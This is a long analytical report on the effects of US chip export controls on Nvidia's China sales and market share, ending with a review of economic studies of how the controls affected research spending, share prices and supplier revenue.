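This is the clearest harm from export controls in Nvidia's accounts. The company had already made or ordered the goods, their main buyers were in one country, and the government stopped the sales on a known date. One can therefore see that most of the $4.5 billion was a real loss without estimating how Nvidia would have done if the sales had been allowed.

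The sales Nvidia would have gone on to make are less certain. Revenue from Chinese companies fell from $9.7 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $4.0 billion in the next quarter. Revenue from all other customers grew by 24%, but total revenue grew by only 6%. It would have grown by 19% if Chinese revenue had held steady and nothing else had changed.

Huang put the lost sales at $15 billion in an interview with the technology newsletter Stratechery, according to a summary by Financial Modeling Prep. Nvidia's accounts show revenue of about $10 billion from Chinese companies over the three quarters after the licence requirement. Revenue would have been $29 billion at the rate of the quarter before the requirement, or about $19 billion at the average rate of fiscal 2025. The shortfall is therefore between $9 billion and $19 billion, which makes Huang's figure plausible. The higher estimate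 may be inflated, since Chinese customers who feared a ban had reason to buy early in 2025.

Even so, the $15 billion is a gross loss. Where Nvidia had not yet ordered the chips, it could use at least some of the manufacturing capacity to supply other customers. The $15 billion also should not be added to the charge, because some of the lost sales would have come from stock that Nvidia wrote off.

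Huang also said the lost sales would cost about $3 billion in tax. That looks high for income tax, which came to about 9% of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of fiscal 2026. At that rate, $15 billion of sales would yield about $1.3 billion.

The H200 was a standard product that Nvidia sold around the world, but by 2026 it was two generations old and harder to sell outside China. Nvidia took a charge of $0.4 billion on H200 stock and orders in the first half of fiscal 2027, because Beijing had restricted imports and demand had weakened. It also had to absorb the 25% tariff on each licensed chip, which it could not pass on to Chinese customers.

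### The two halves of Kress's forecast

Kress correctly forecast that the rules she was warning about would not hurt Nvidia soon. They arrived in October 2023, and Nvidia's revenue rose from $13.5 billion in the quarter to July 2023 to about $22 billion in the quarter to January 2024, even as China's share of data-centre sales fell sharply. She was also right about the reason, which was strong demand from customers outside China. Her forecast is more credible because Nvidia was arguing against the rules at the time and had nothing to gain in Washington from admitting that they would do no immediate harm.

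The forecast did not cover the H20 ban, which came a year and a half later and had an immediate and material effect. By then Nvidia had built a large business around the H20, a chip it made for China.

The long-term half of Kress's forecast assumed a ban on sales of data-centre chips to China. The October 2023 rules were not a complete ban, and Nvidia could still sell the H20. Its revenue from Chinese companies doubled in fiscal 2025 to $25.0 billion. This growth does not count against the forecast, because the ban Kress described was not yet in force. It does show that the industry could keep a good deal of Chinese business as long as Washington allowed sales of weaker chips.

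The condition has mostly held since April 2025. Nvidia's revenue from Chinese companies fell by 21% in fiscal 2026, and almost half of what remained came from the first quarter, before the H20 ban had much effect. Kress's June prediction of an "impact on our future business and financial results" therefore came true, but the effect was modest for a company of Nvidia's size. The H20 charge equalled about 3% of its pre-tax profit for the year.

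It is too early to judge whether the loss is permanent. Some Chinese customers still wanted licensed chips in the quarter to October 2026, but the $2.4 billion they spent was about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Sales have been very low for nineteen months, but because both governments restrict the trade, this does not show whether Chinese customers would return if the restrictions were lifted. Nvidia's claim that its share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero does not settle the question either, because that share could recover.

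Huang said in June 2025 that Nvidia's forecasts would no longer include China, according to Fortune (2025). Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* reported that in November 2026 the company forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, which was more than analysts expected and did not count any licensed sales to China.

### Nvidia's reply

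Nvidia's best answer is that lost sales still hurt a company that is growing rapidly. Huang told CNBC in May 2025 that China's AI market would probably be worth $50 billion within two or three years, and that it would be "a tremendous loss not to address it as an American company" (Fortune, 2025).

The argument is strongest over several years, because Nvidia is partly responsible for the shortage. It reserves memory and factory capacity long in advance, based on expected sales. If it had counted on Chinese customers, it would presumably have reserved more and might have supplied them without taking chips from anyone else. On this view, the example of the 1,000 accelerators is wrong for any period long enough to build new capacity, because without controls the number would have been 1,250.

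It is doubtful that Nvidia could have obtained much more supply. Its suppliers also needed time to expand, and it was still short of supply in 2026 even after enormously increasing its commitments. The reply is therefore weaker for 2023 and 2024, when Nvidia could hardly have planned for so much demand, than it will be once suppliers catch up.

Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $424 billion if its latest forecast is right. Winning half of Huang's $50 billion market would add $25 billion, or about 6%. That is a substantial sum, but losing it would not threaten Nvidia's business.

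Chinese companies also rented Nvidia's accelerators in data centres abroad, and the loss that Jefferies forecast from the November 2026 rule implies that this business was large. If so, Nvidia recovered part of its lost Chinese sales through customers elsewhere, and the new rule puts those sales at risk too.

Nvidia also warned investors in 2026 that demand for its products could fall if developers ran popular open-source AI models mainly on competitors' chips. This could happen if Chinese engineers adapt their software to domestic accelerators, and Nvidia might then lose customers outside China too. Nvidia's accounts cannot measure this loss because it would appear years after the sales that caused it, and the figures to October 2026 show no sign of it.

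## Nvidia's claim that its Chinese market share fell from 95% to zero

In October 2025 Jensen Huang quantified the permanent loss that Kress had warned of, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had gone from 95% to zero. He blamed American policy. The figure is right only if the market is defined narrowly. It is harder to say who is to blame, because Washington has twice reopened the market since July 2025, and both times Beijing held Chinese companies back from buying.

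### What Huang said

Huang first claimed a smaller fall. On 21 May 2025, he told reporters in Taipei that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95% in January 2021, when Joe Biden became president, to 50%, according to Dyos (2025) in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*. He called export controls "a failure" that had given Chinese rivals the energy and government support to develop faster.

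By October, Huang was putting Nvidia's Chinese market share at zero, down from 50%. *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025) quotes him telling the trading firm Citadel Securities that Nvidia was "100% out of China". In spring 2026 he repeated the figure in an interview with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, and said the American policy had "already largely backfired", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News reported in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

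Huang's tone had changed by mid-October 2026, when he called Nvidia's opportunity in China "large and growing", so he seems not to think the loss is permanent. *What Nvidia's CEO told Fortune about China* (Nusca, 2026) reports this remark and adds that he expected tension between the two governments to last a long time. Huang resigned as chief executive a month later but was back by 24 November, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

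None of these reports gives a source for the 95% or the 50%, or explains whether Huang measured share by chips sold or by revenue. He was lobbying against the controls, and a steep fall helped his argument.

By Huang's figures, Nvidia's share roughly halved between early 2021 and May 2025, but its revenue from Chinese companies doubled in fiscal 2025 alone. A company can lose share while selling more if the market grows faster than its sales. Nvidia's sales collapsed only during the later drop from 50% to zero, which took about five months.

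### How the answer depends on what one counts

Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators to China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. That gave Nvidia 34% of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28%, and Alibaba's chip unit came third with 7%.

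IDC's growth rates imply that suppliers shipped about 1.9 million accelerators to China in the first half of 2025, a year earlier, and that about 1.2 million of them, or 64%, were Nvidia's. *Nvidia Çin'de kan kaybediyor*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, puts Nvidia's share for the whole of 2025 at 55%. If total shipments were about equal in the two halves of the year, Nvidia still had about 46% of the market in the second half, when Huang said it had none.

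Hardly any of the 678,000 chips in early 2026 can have been the H200s that Washington had licensed. BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent'* reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in April that Nvidia had not yet sold any to China. The licensed H200s brought in less than $0.9 billion in the quarter to July. That is at most about 33,000 chips at roughly $27,000 each, the price given in ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*.

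The H20 does not fill the gap either, because Nvidia shipped none to China between February and April, according to Duprey (2026) in *Jensen Huang Said Its China AI Business Was Dead*. Most of IDC's count must have been something else, such as weaker graphics cards that need no licence, or accelerators that middlemen brought in. Duprey writes that the count includes hardware Nvidia may not have sold directly or legally. Baptista and Pan noted that IDC did not specify the products or say whether they included smuggled chips.

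Huang's figure of zero therefore makes sense only for data-centre accelerators that Nvidia itself sells to China. Nvidia made the same narrow claim in its August 2026 filing, which said it was "effectively excluded" from China's data-centre computing market.

| What one counts | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's share of all AI accelerators shipped to China | 64% | 34% |
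| Nvidia's share of GPUs shipped to China | 90% | 68% |
| Licensed H200s as a share of all accelerators | – | under 2% |

The middle row counts only GPUs, the chips that Nvidia makes and that were long the standard for training AI models. It leaves out the other types of accelerator that Huawei and most of its Chinese rivals sell. Huang's 95% may have been a share of GPUs, since Nvidia still had 90% by that measure in early 2025. If so, his 50% for May 2025 must have been a share of a wider market, and the two figures are not comparable.

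Nvidia's share also depends on whether it is measured by number of chips, money or computing power. Suppose a Chinese company buys 20 H200s and 80 domestic chips that match the H20 in price and performance. An H200 is roughly six times as powerful as an H20, but ServerNews reported that Nvidia planned to charge about 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight H200s, against 1.2 million for eight H20s. Nvidia's share of this purchase is 20% by number, 24% by money and 60% by computing power. IDC counted a modest graphics card and a top accelerator as one chip each, so Nvidia's share of computing power could have been well above or well below IDC's 34%.

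Huang was also talking about new sales. Chips keep working for years, so Nvidia's share of the chips in use falls much more slowly. Nvidia supplied nearly half of the accelerators shipped to China in the eighteen months to June 2026, if shipments in the second half of 2025 were about as large as in the first.

Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that would not appear in any count of legal sales to China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from data centres rented abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, Hindustan Times reported. If most of those chips are Nvidia's, as seems likely, the company could supply well over a third of the computing power that Chinese companies use without selling any accelerators in China. The November 2026 rule on remote access is aimed at the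 rented data centres.

Evidence of such use has been growing. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* cites a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese AI models which suggest that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after the H200. Washington has never allowed Blackwell accelerators into China. The Standard's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* says that Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese tenders, contracts and company reports and found projects worth $3.2 billion based on H100, H200 and H800 chips. That sum includes buildings and power supply, and some of the projects are only plans, so it is better evidence of Chinese institutions' demand for the chips than of how many they have.

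Investment research firm Bernstein put Nvidia's share of China's AI GPU market at 66% in 2024 and forecast that it would fall to about 8% in the coming years, with domestic suppliers meeting up to 80% of demand. Tom's Hardware reports these figures without saying whether they are based on units or revenue. The 66% is close to IDC's 64% for early 2025, and both are well above the 50% Huang gave in May 2025. The forecast has no firm date and cannot yet be judged, though Nvidia's share was still well above 8% by mid-2026, according to IDC.

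*出口管制埋下伏笔！黄仁勋离职前英伟达已遭遇国产芯片冲击* (2026), a user-uploaded post on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites a bolder forecast from an unnamed institution that Chinese chips will take nearly 90% of the market in 2026. This can hardly be a share of shipments as IDC counts them. IDC expected the market to grow by 19% in 2026, to perhaps 4.5 million chips, so the 678,000 that Nvidia shipped by June would already be about 15% of the year's total.

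### Which government closed the market

From October 2022 to April 2025, American performance limits made the chips Nvidia could sell in China worse but did not shut it out of the market. Chinese companies bought the A800 and H800, and then the H20, which brought in $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025. According to Bernstein, Nvidia kept two-thirds of the market through two rounds of limits. But the limits also lowered the standard Huawei had to meet, because they held Nvidia to a chip with a sixth of the H200's computing power.

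Washington alone shut the H20 out of China, through its licence requirement of April 2025. Nvidia sold no H20s to customers based in China in the following quarter, according to the filing quoted in TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero*. Beijing's instructions to stop buying came later. If Huang had claimed a zero share in June 2025, he would have been right about the number (for licensed accelerators) and about who was to blame.

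In July the United States said it would grant licences again. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over supposed security risks in the H20, according to the timeline in Caixin's *U.S. Export Ban Wipes Out Nvidia’s China Market, CEO Says* (2025). Nvidia replied that its chips contained no back doors or kill switches. The United States then granted the licences in return for 15% of the revenue, but Beijing told Chinese companies to stop buying. Nvidia had promised its customers there about 700,000 H20s. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reported that Nvidia halted production and that thousands of finished parts lay unused at an American packaging company. In September China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law in its purchase of the networking company Mellanox, a case it had opened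 in December 2024.

When Huang told Citadel Securities on 6 October that "whatever policy we implemented" had lost America the market, American licences for the H20 were in force, and so was a Chinese instruction not to buy it. He left out that the Chinese government was by then blocking the sales. However, members of Congress had given Beijing a pretext in May by proposing the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify where their chips are. A foreign buyer might well see that as a tracking device.

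The H200 was a second and better test because it was far more powerful than any chip Nvidia had recently been allowed to sell in China. Reuters' sources said in late December 2025 that Nvidia hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 of them by mid-February if Beijing agreed, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Chinese officials had held emergency meetings on whether to allow the deliveries. One proposal was to make companies buy a set proportion of domestic chips with every H200. Officials also asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they needed and what for, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

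Beijing then approved purchases in small and shrinking amounts. In January it reportedly cleared 400,000 H200s for large internet companies, while telling them to buy only what was necessary. According to BGR, a source told Reuters that the contracts were "too restrictive" and had not led to purchases, and both governments had attached conditions. Lutnick blamed Beijing, which he said wanted to keep investment in its own industry. His department writes the American rules, so he has an interest in blaming Beijing, but his account fits the later reports. By July approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, for training models only, and officials wanted companies to run the models on Chinese processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

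Nvidia's sales to China picked up in the quarter to October 2026, when it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there. That is equivalent to about 90,000 H200s, or perhaps 7% to 9% of a quarter's shipments of accelerators to China. Huang's figure of zero was therefore out of date for that quarter on the narrow measure behind his claim.

These sales are hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s that Reuters' sources said were waiting in Hong Kong. At $27,000 each, those chips would be worth about $16 billion, but Nvidia has reported at most $3.3 billion of licensed sales since the reopening. Either Nvidia has not yet booked most of the stockpile as sales to China, or the sources' number is too high. If their number is right and Beijing had let all 600,000 chips in during the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share of shipments would have been 49% instead of 34%.

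Nobody outside Nvidia can say who ended this last reopening. Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026, the day after Washington published its rule on remote access and while Congress was pressing for more restrictions. The US had granted licences for 10 Chinese companies, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) does not report that any were withdrawn. According to The Vanguard USA, Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, said that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped. Nvidia may have given up on a trade that earned it little and was eroding its political support in Washington.

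### Would the buyers return?

Chinese companies have not been free to buy Nvidia's accelerators since April 2025, so the next best evidence is what they tried to buy.

| Nvidia product | Ordered by or promised to Chinese customers | Sold to them under licence |
|---|---|---|
| H20, after the July 2025 reopening | about 700,000 | about 3,000 |
| H200, after the December 2025 reopening | over 2 million | about 120,000 at most |
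| RTX Pro 5500 graphics card, autumn 2026 | over 3 million | needs no licence; deliveries not known |

(The numbers sold divide Nvidia's reported revenue by the prices above, so they are rough.)

The H200 orders for 2026 were almost three times what Nvidia had in stock, ServerNews reported. ByteDance alone planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips that year if Beijing let it, up from about 85 billion in 2025. The RTX Pro 5500 is a weaker card that complies with the American limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than $35 billion of them at list price, and Nvidia told customers it could not guarantee supply, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says (1)* (2026). Three million cards would be 50% more than all the accelerators shipped to China in the first half of 2026.

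Orders exaggerate demand when goods are scarce, because a company that expects to get a third of what it orders will order three times what it needs. All these figures also come from unnamed people. Prices are harder to inflate. CNA reported that by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers who had designed their data centres to work without Nvidia would not pay that, and Beijing would not need to tell companies to refuse the chips if they did not want them.

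Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that the rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China", The Indian Express reported. He would have less reason to object if domestic chips could do the same work, so his reaction also suggests that they cannot.

Running finished models, a task called inference, is different because it needs less powerful chips than training. Shipments of accelerators other than GPUs rose by nearly 80% in the first half of 2026, and IDC found that internet companies, telecoms companies and government agencies were adopting them. The AI company DeepSeek trained its early models on Nvidia chips but adapted its V4 model to Huawei's as well, according to 凤凰网. *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, who argued that as more developers adapt their software to domestic hardware,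 Nvidia will face tougher competition in China even if Washington relents. The article appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper with an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion does follow from the cost of switching back.

This is design-out as the industry predicted it, though state direction has helped it along. Beijing lets companies apply for H200s to train models but tells them to run those models on Chinese chips, which has pushed them towards domestic suppliers in the part of the market where switching was easiest. Outsiders cannot tell how many would have switched without that push.

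It is too early to judge whether Nvidia's loss of the Chinese market is permanent, but the evidence so far is against the idea that customers are leaving by choice. Most of the big internet companies would evidently buy again if they could. The Chinese state, however, has kept Nvidia out for sixteen months, apart from small quantities, and could do so indefinitely. Nvidia loses the sales either way, but the two explanations have opposite implications for Washington. Easing US controls would bring back customers who are waiting for Washington's permission, but not those waiting for Beijing's.

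The next large test may be some years away. In November 2026 President Trump suggested that the United States could let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The graphics cards offer an earlier test. If Nvidia can make the RTX Pro 5500 in quantity, and Chinese companies take delivery instead of cancelling, IDC's figures for 2027 should show it. IDC already expected some recovery in GPU shipments, which fell by 26% in the first half of 2026. It forecast a fall of only 9% for the full year, which implies growth in the second half.

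### Would China have shut Nvidia out anyway?

One argument for Huang's side is that Beijing had wanted to replace foreign chips since it launched Made in China 2025 a decade ago, yet for years this did Nvidia no visible harm. In 2021, six years into the plan, Nvidia had almost the whole market by Huang's account. Varas and Varadarajan did not expect Chinese companies to give up American graphics processors voluntarily, because they had almost no other suppliers.

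The controls gave Huawei customers who could no longer get Nvidia's best chips, and those customers brought revenue and engineers who reported faults. The controls also made American supply look unreliable, because Washington kept banning chips it had first allowed. A Chinese official would have been foolish to advise companies to depend on the next permitted chip. On this view, Beijing's refusals of 2025 and 2026 were themselves a result of the controls, so it doesn't matter that China blocked the last sales. The news site 凤凰网 also attributes the decline to insecure supply rather than weak products.

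The timing supports this argument up to the summer of 2025, but less well afterwards. A buyer who fears being cut off should stock up while it can, and Chinese chipmakers did so with foreign equipment, with financial support from Beijing. But Beijing kept out an accelerator that Chinese companies badly wanted and no domestic supplier could match. This looks like industrial policy, since China has accelerator makers to protect but no immersion scanners worth protecting. The Financial Times reported that a list of approved AI hardware suppliers, drawn up by China in late 2025, included Huawei and Cambricon but not Nvidia. The proposal to tie each H200 to domestic purchases had the same aim.

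People who think China would have closed the market anyway can also point to the rapid growth of its own suppliers. Shipments by companies other than Nvidia nearly doubled in a year, to about 1.3 million chips in the first half of 2026. If Nvidia had shipped as many chips as a year earlier and the others had grown as they did, its share would have fallen from 64% to 48%, about half the actual fall. This calculation overstates their case, because some of that growth filled the gap Nvidia left.

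Their case is weak on timing. Nothing suggests that Beijing would have rejected Nvidia's best chips in 2022 or 2023, when Chinese companies had no serious substitute and were racing to build AI models. Beijing was able to refuse the H20 in August 2025 because Huawei was by then shipping hundreds of thousands of accelerators a year, and Huawei owed much of that business to the controls. Without the controls, China would probably still have restricted Nvidia's sales, but later and more gradually. Washington therefore bears most of the responsibility for Nvidia's losses up to mid-2025, while Beijing bears at least as much as Washington for the losses since.

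Huang leaves out one US export control that helped Nvidia. The 2020 rules cut Huawei, Nvidia's strongest Chinese rival, off from the best foreign chip factories, and the equipment rules have since limited what Chinese factories can make for Huawei. Without any export controls, Nvidia could have sold its best chips in China, but Huawei could have competed with chips made by the same Taiwanese manufacturer. Nvidia's share would then probably have been much higher than 34% but well below 95%.

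## Studies of research spending and share prices

Economists can estimate the effect of export controls by comparing affected companies with similar unaffected ones. If the two groups would have grown similarly without the controls, the difference between them is the controls' effect. This is a better test of the warning about research than industry totals, which rose for many reasons.

Two such studies seem to conflict. One, from the think tank CSIS, found no sign that export controls had hurt research at leading chip companies. The other, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the controls had reduced American suppliers' sales, profits and employment.

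### Research budgets at 30 chip companies

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, covers the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock index of chip and equipment makers, as of 30 September 2024. Schumacher read transcripts of their earnings calls and used managers' statements to sort the companies into those affected by the Huawei listing of May 2019, those affected by the October 2022 rules, and those affected by neither. Two companies were in both affected groups.

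He then totaled each company's research spending, and separately its patent filings, over the two years before a control and the two years after it. He weighted every company equally in his averages so that the largest would not dominate.

| Control | Companies | Change in research spending | Change in patent filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | Affected | about +30% | +21% |
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | Unaffected | about +30% | +12% |
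| Rules of October 2022 | Affected | +68% | – |
| Rules of October 2022 | Unaffected | +27% | – |

The midpoints of the two periods are two years apart, so an increase of 68% means growth of about 30% a year, and 27% means about 13% a year.

Schumacher could not count patents for the 2022 rules, because patent offices publish applications about 18 months after companies file them. In the study's introduction, he nevertheless says that the companies affected in 2022 had a larger rise in filings. He also found no managers who told investors on calls that the controls had reduced innovation. That is weak evidence, since managers use these calls to reassure shareholders, but a real cut in research would have appeared in the accounts, and somebody would probably have asked about it.

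He offers four reasons why research held up. The 2022 rules restricted chips and tools for AI data centres, so the companies they affected were also the ones that gained most from the AI boom. Governments in the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea were promising the industry subsidies, which signalled long-term support. The companies kept their most demanding customers and partners, such as American cloud companies and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and went on learning from them. Leading chip companies also have large market shares and profits, so they could lose some revenue without cutting research.

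All four may help explain why neither group cut its research spending. Only the first clearly explains why the affected companies raised theirs so much faster, because the subsidies and the partnerships were open to much of the industry.

### How the AI boom distorts the comparison

Taken at face value, the comparison means that the 2022 controls raised research spending by about a third (1.68 ÷ 1.27 = 1.32). A company might spend somewhat more on research to get around a trade barrier, but an effect that large is hard to believe. The two groups almost certainly would have grown at different rates even without the controls, because Washington restricted the products it considered most important for AI, which customers everywhere wanted.

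Schumacher's comparison can miss research spending lost to the controls, as a hypothetical company shows. The company spent $100 million on research in the two years before the controls and $168 million in the two years after. Without the controls, it would have sold more chips and spent $180 million on research. The controls therefore reduced its research spending by $12 million, or about 7%, but in the comparison it did far better than the unaffected companies.

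His result therefore counts against the prediction that research spending would fall. In 2020 BCG had forecast a drop of 13% to 25% even under the milder restrictions of the time. The result cannot show that spending is as high as it would have been without the controls, because that depends on how much the AI boom alone would have added.

The groups are also small. Suppose ten companies were affected in 2022. If seven of them had raised research by 27%, the same as the unaffected companies, the other three would have needed to raise it by about 164% each to bring the average to 68%. Three very successful companies could account for the whole gap. Counting companies equally keeps the largest budgets from dominating the average, but it doesn't limit the effect of extreme growth rates.

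Schumacher sampled companies that were in the index at the end of the period. A company that had shrunk badly since 2022 might have dropped out by then, in which case the study would have missed the harm it was meant to measure. Sorting companies by their earnings calls has a similar weakness, because a company that lost a little business in China and never mentioned it would count as unaffected.

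The study also ends around the time of the December 2024 equipment rules, well before the April 2025 H20 ban. Those measures did more visible damage, the first to Applied's Chinese sales and the second to Nvidia's chip inventory.

The comparison for 2019 is more informative, because AI sales had not yet started growing quickly. Affected and unaffected companies raised research spending at the same rate, and the affected ones increased their patent filings faster. But the Huawei listing was a mild test, because it covered one customer, which at first could still buy foreign-made chips.

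### How an event study works

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers the US government had put on the Entity List or one of two related lists. One is for military users, and the other is for buyers whose legitimacy officials could not confirm. Most of the suppliers made electronics or industrial machinery. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* called this the only prominent study so far of what the controls had cost the American chip industry, although the study also covers other industries.

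To measure the effect on share prices, the economists used an event study. The method starts from the idea that investors quickly work news about a company's future profits into its share price. The difficulty is that share prices move every day for other reasons. The economists therefore estimated how each share normally moved with the market, using the period from 150 to 50 days before the announcement. From that they predicted what it would have done around the announcement if nothing unusual had happened:

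abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

Suppose a share normally moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. On the day Washington lists one of the company's customers, the market rises by 1% and the share falls by 0.8%. The predicted return is +1.2%, so the abnormal return is −2.0%. The sum of the abnormal returns over several weeks is the cumulative abnormal return, which is the investors' estimate of the damage. The economists also adjusted their models because small and large companies, or cheap and expensive shares, tend to move differently.

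Share prices should reflect the net outcome, since investors care about lost sales only to the extent that a company cannot replace them. Unlike annual accounts, they should also reflect losses many years away. That makes them attractive for testing a warning about permanent harm, but they measure what investors expected, and investors may have been wrong.

### The fall in share prices

The sample contained 250 events from 2010 to 2022, involving 156 suppliers, some of which had several customers on the lists. Over the 20 days after an announcement, the suppliers' shares did about 2.5% worse than predicted. Most of the fall came in the first few days, and the shares had moved normally in the ten days before the announcement. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together the suppliers lost about $130 billion.

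The average hides a wide spread. In at least a quarter of the events the supplier's shares did over 2% better than predicted.

The $130 billion figure is also less reliable than the 2.5%. The economists multiplied the average supplier's loss by the number of suppliers. The true total is lower if large companies' shares fell by a smaller percentage than small companies', which seems likely because one Chinese customer matters less to a large company. The total also covers suppliers in every industry and more than a decade of listings, so it does not measure the cost of the chip controls alone.

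Many of the listings came while the United States and China were also raising tariffs on each other. The models remove the general market's reaction to such news, but not the stronger reaction of companies that sell to China. The wider trade war may therefore have caused some of the fall.

A fall of 2.5% is roughly what one would expect if investors thought that losing this one customer would permanently cut the supplier's future profits by 2.5%. That is real harm, but far less than the "enormous damage" that Jensen Huang expected from losing the whole Chinese market.

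### Sales, jobs and bank loans

To measure the effects on suppliers' business, Crosignani and colleagues compared the suppliers' accounts with those of similar-sized exporters to China in the same industry, from three years before the first listing of a customer to three years after. Tariffs should have affected both groups, because the comparison companies also sold to China. The data covered 655 companies from 2007 to 2022, 126 of them affected by the listings.

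| Affected suppliers, compared with similar exporters | Change |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Cash flow, relative to its average | −20% |
| Operating profit, relative to its average | −25% |
| Investment in buildings and equipment | No significant change |
| Bank term loans | −47% |
| Bank credit lines | No significant change |

(The figure for term loans is calculated from the study's coefficient. The result for operating profit is the least certain of those that show a change.)

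Banks also charged the affected suppliers higher interest margins and lent to them for shorter periods. The lending data come from the Federal Reserve's confidential records of large banks' loans and cover only 71 affected suppliers.

The economists left out 17 suppliers whose shares had not fallen most when their customer was first listed, because they judged that the listing had barely affected them. This may bias the results towards harm, since choosing cases by how badly investors reacted will tend to select the worse outcomes. The economists say the results are similar but less precise when these suppliers are included.

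The suppliers' total number of customers fell by about 13%, and they gained no significant number of new ones in the United States or in friendly countries over the following three years. This supports the industry's argument that a company without Nvidia's queue of buyers cannot simply redirect its sales.

Affected suppliers also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were on no list, and formed fewer new ones. The economists put the fall in new relationships at 60% to 68%, and *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, repeats the figure. Their coefficients imply a smaller fall, of 38% to 41%. The economists seem to have converted a coefficient of −0.472 as if it were positive, which turns a 38% fall into a 60% one.

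Even the smaller figure matters for the claim that American companies would lose China for good, because no rule stopped these sales. The economists think suppliers pulled back because they feared new controls, or feared that a buyer would pass the goods to a listed company. But the data show when a relationship ended, not who ended it. Some of these customers may have left because they no longer trusted American supply, which would be the design-out the industry predicted.

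### Whether the two studies conflict

| | CSIS | New York Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 30 leading chip and equipment makers | US suppliers in many industries, of all sizes |
| Controls | Huawei listing of 2019, rules of October 2022 | Listings of Chinese organisations |
| Comparison | Unaffected companies in the same index | Exporters to China of similar size and industry |
| Outcomes | Research spending, patents | Share price, revenue, profit, jobs, loans |

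The studies mostly measure different things. An affected supplier in the New York Fed's sample could have grown and still earned 8.6% less than it otherwise would have. If similar exporters had grown by 20%, it would have grown by about 10%.

A shortfall of that size would also be hard to see in the CSIS data. If the Huawei listing cut affected companies' revenue by 8.6%, and their research spending by the same proportion, spending that grew by 30% would have grown by about 42% without the listing. A gap of 12 percentage points could easily go unnoticed in a comparison of 30 very different companies.

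The two studies do disagree on revenue. Schumacher did not study it closely, but he says it showed the same pattern as research spending. The studies most likely disagree because they covered different companies. Half of the affected suppliers in the New York Fed's data had assets of less than about $2 billion, while the companies in the index were leaders in their fields with large profits. The New York Fed's accounting data also end in 2022, just as the October rules arrived and before most of the AI boom.

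Neither study settles the claim about research, because Crosignani and colleagues did not measure research spending. But if the suppliers they studied had cut all their costs in line with revenue, profit would also have fallen by about 8.6%. It fell by far more, so their costs, which include research, must have fallen less than their sales. Shareholders seem to have borne much of the loss, at least for three years, which BCG's model did not allow for.

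Macchiavelli, a co-author of the New York Fed study, has since called the controls "a self-inflicted wound" because they reduce American leverage and push China towards independence. He was writing in *Back & Forth 5*, a written debate that CSIS published. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS replied that the controls do cost American companies sales and profits, but that the proper measure is how those companies stand against foreign rivals. An American company that earns less can still keep its lead if its competitors cannot sell to China either.

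This is a fair measure of whether the policy works, but it does not test the industry's warning that American companies would have less money for research. That could be true even if every rival had less as well. Foreign competitors matter to this measure because, if they take the sales that American companies lose, their research budgets grow as American ones shrink.

### Newer studies

In *Throwing sand in the chips*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), economists at the European Commission's research centre, tested whether foreign competitors gained. They used monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024 and found that the US controls on products reduced US chip exports to China by 21%. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China did not change significantly, but other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the European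 Union and 65% for Japan.

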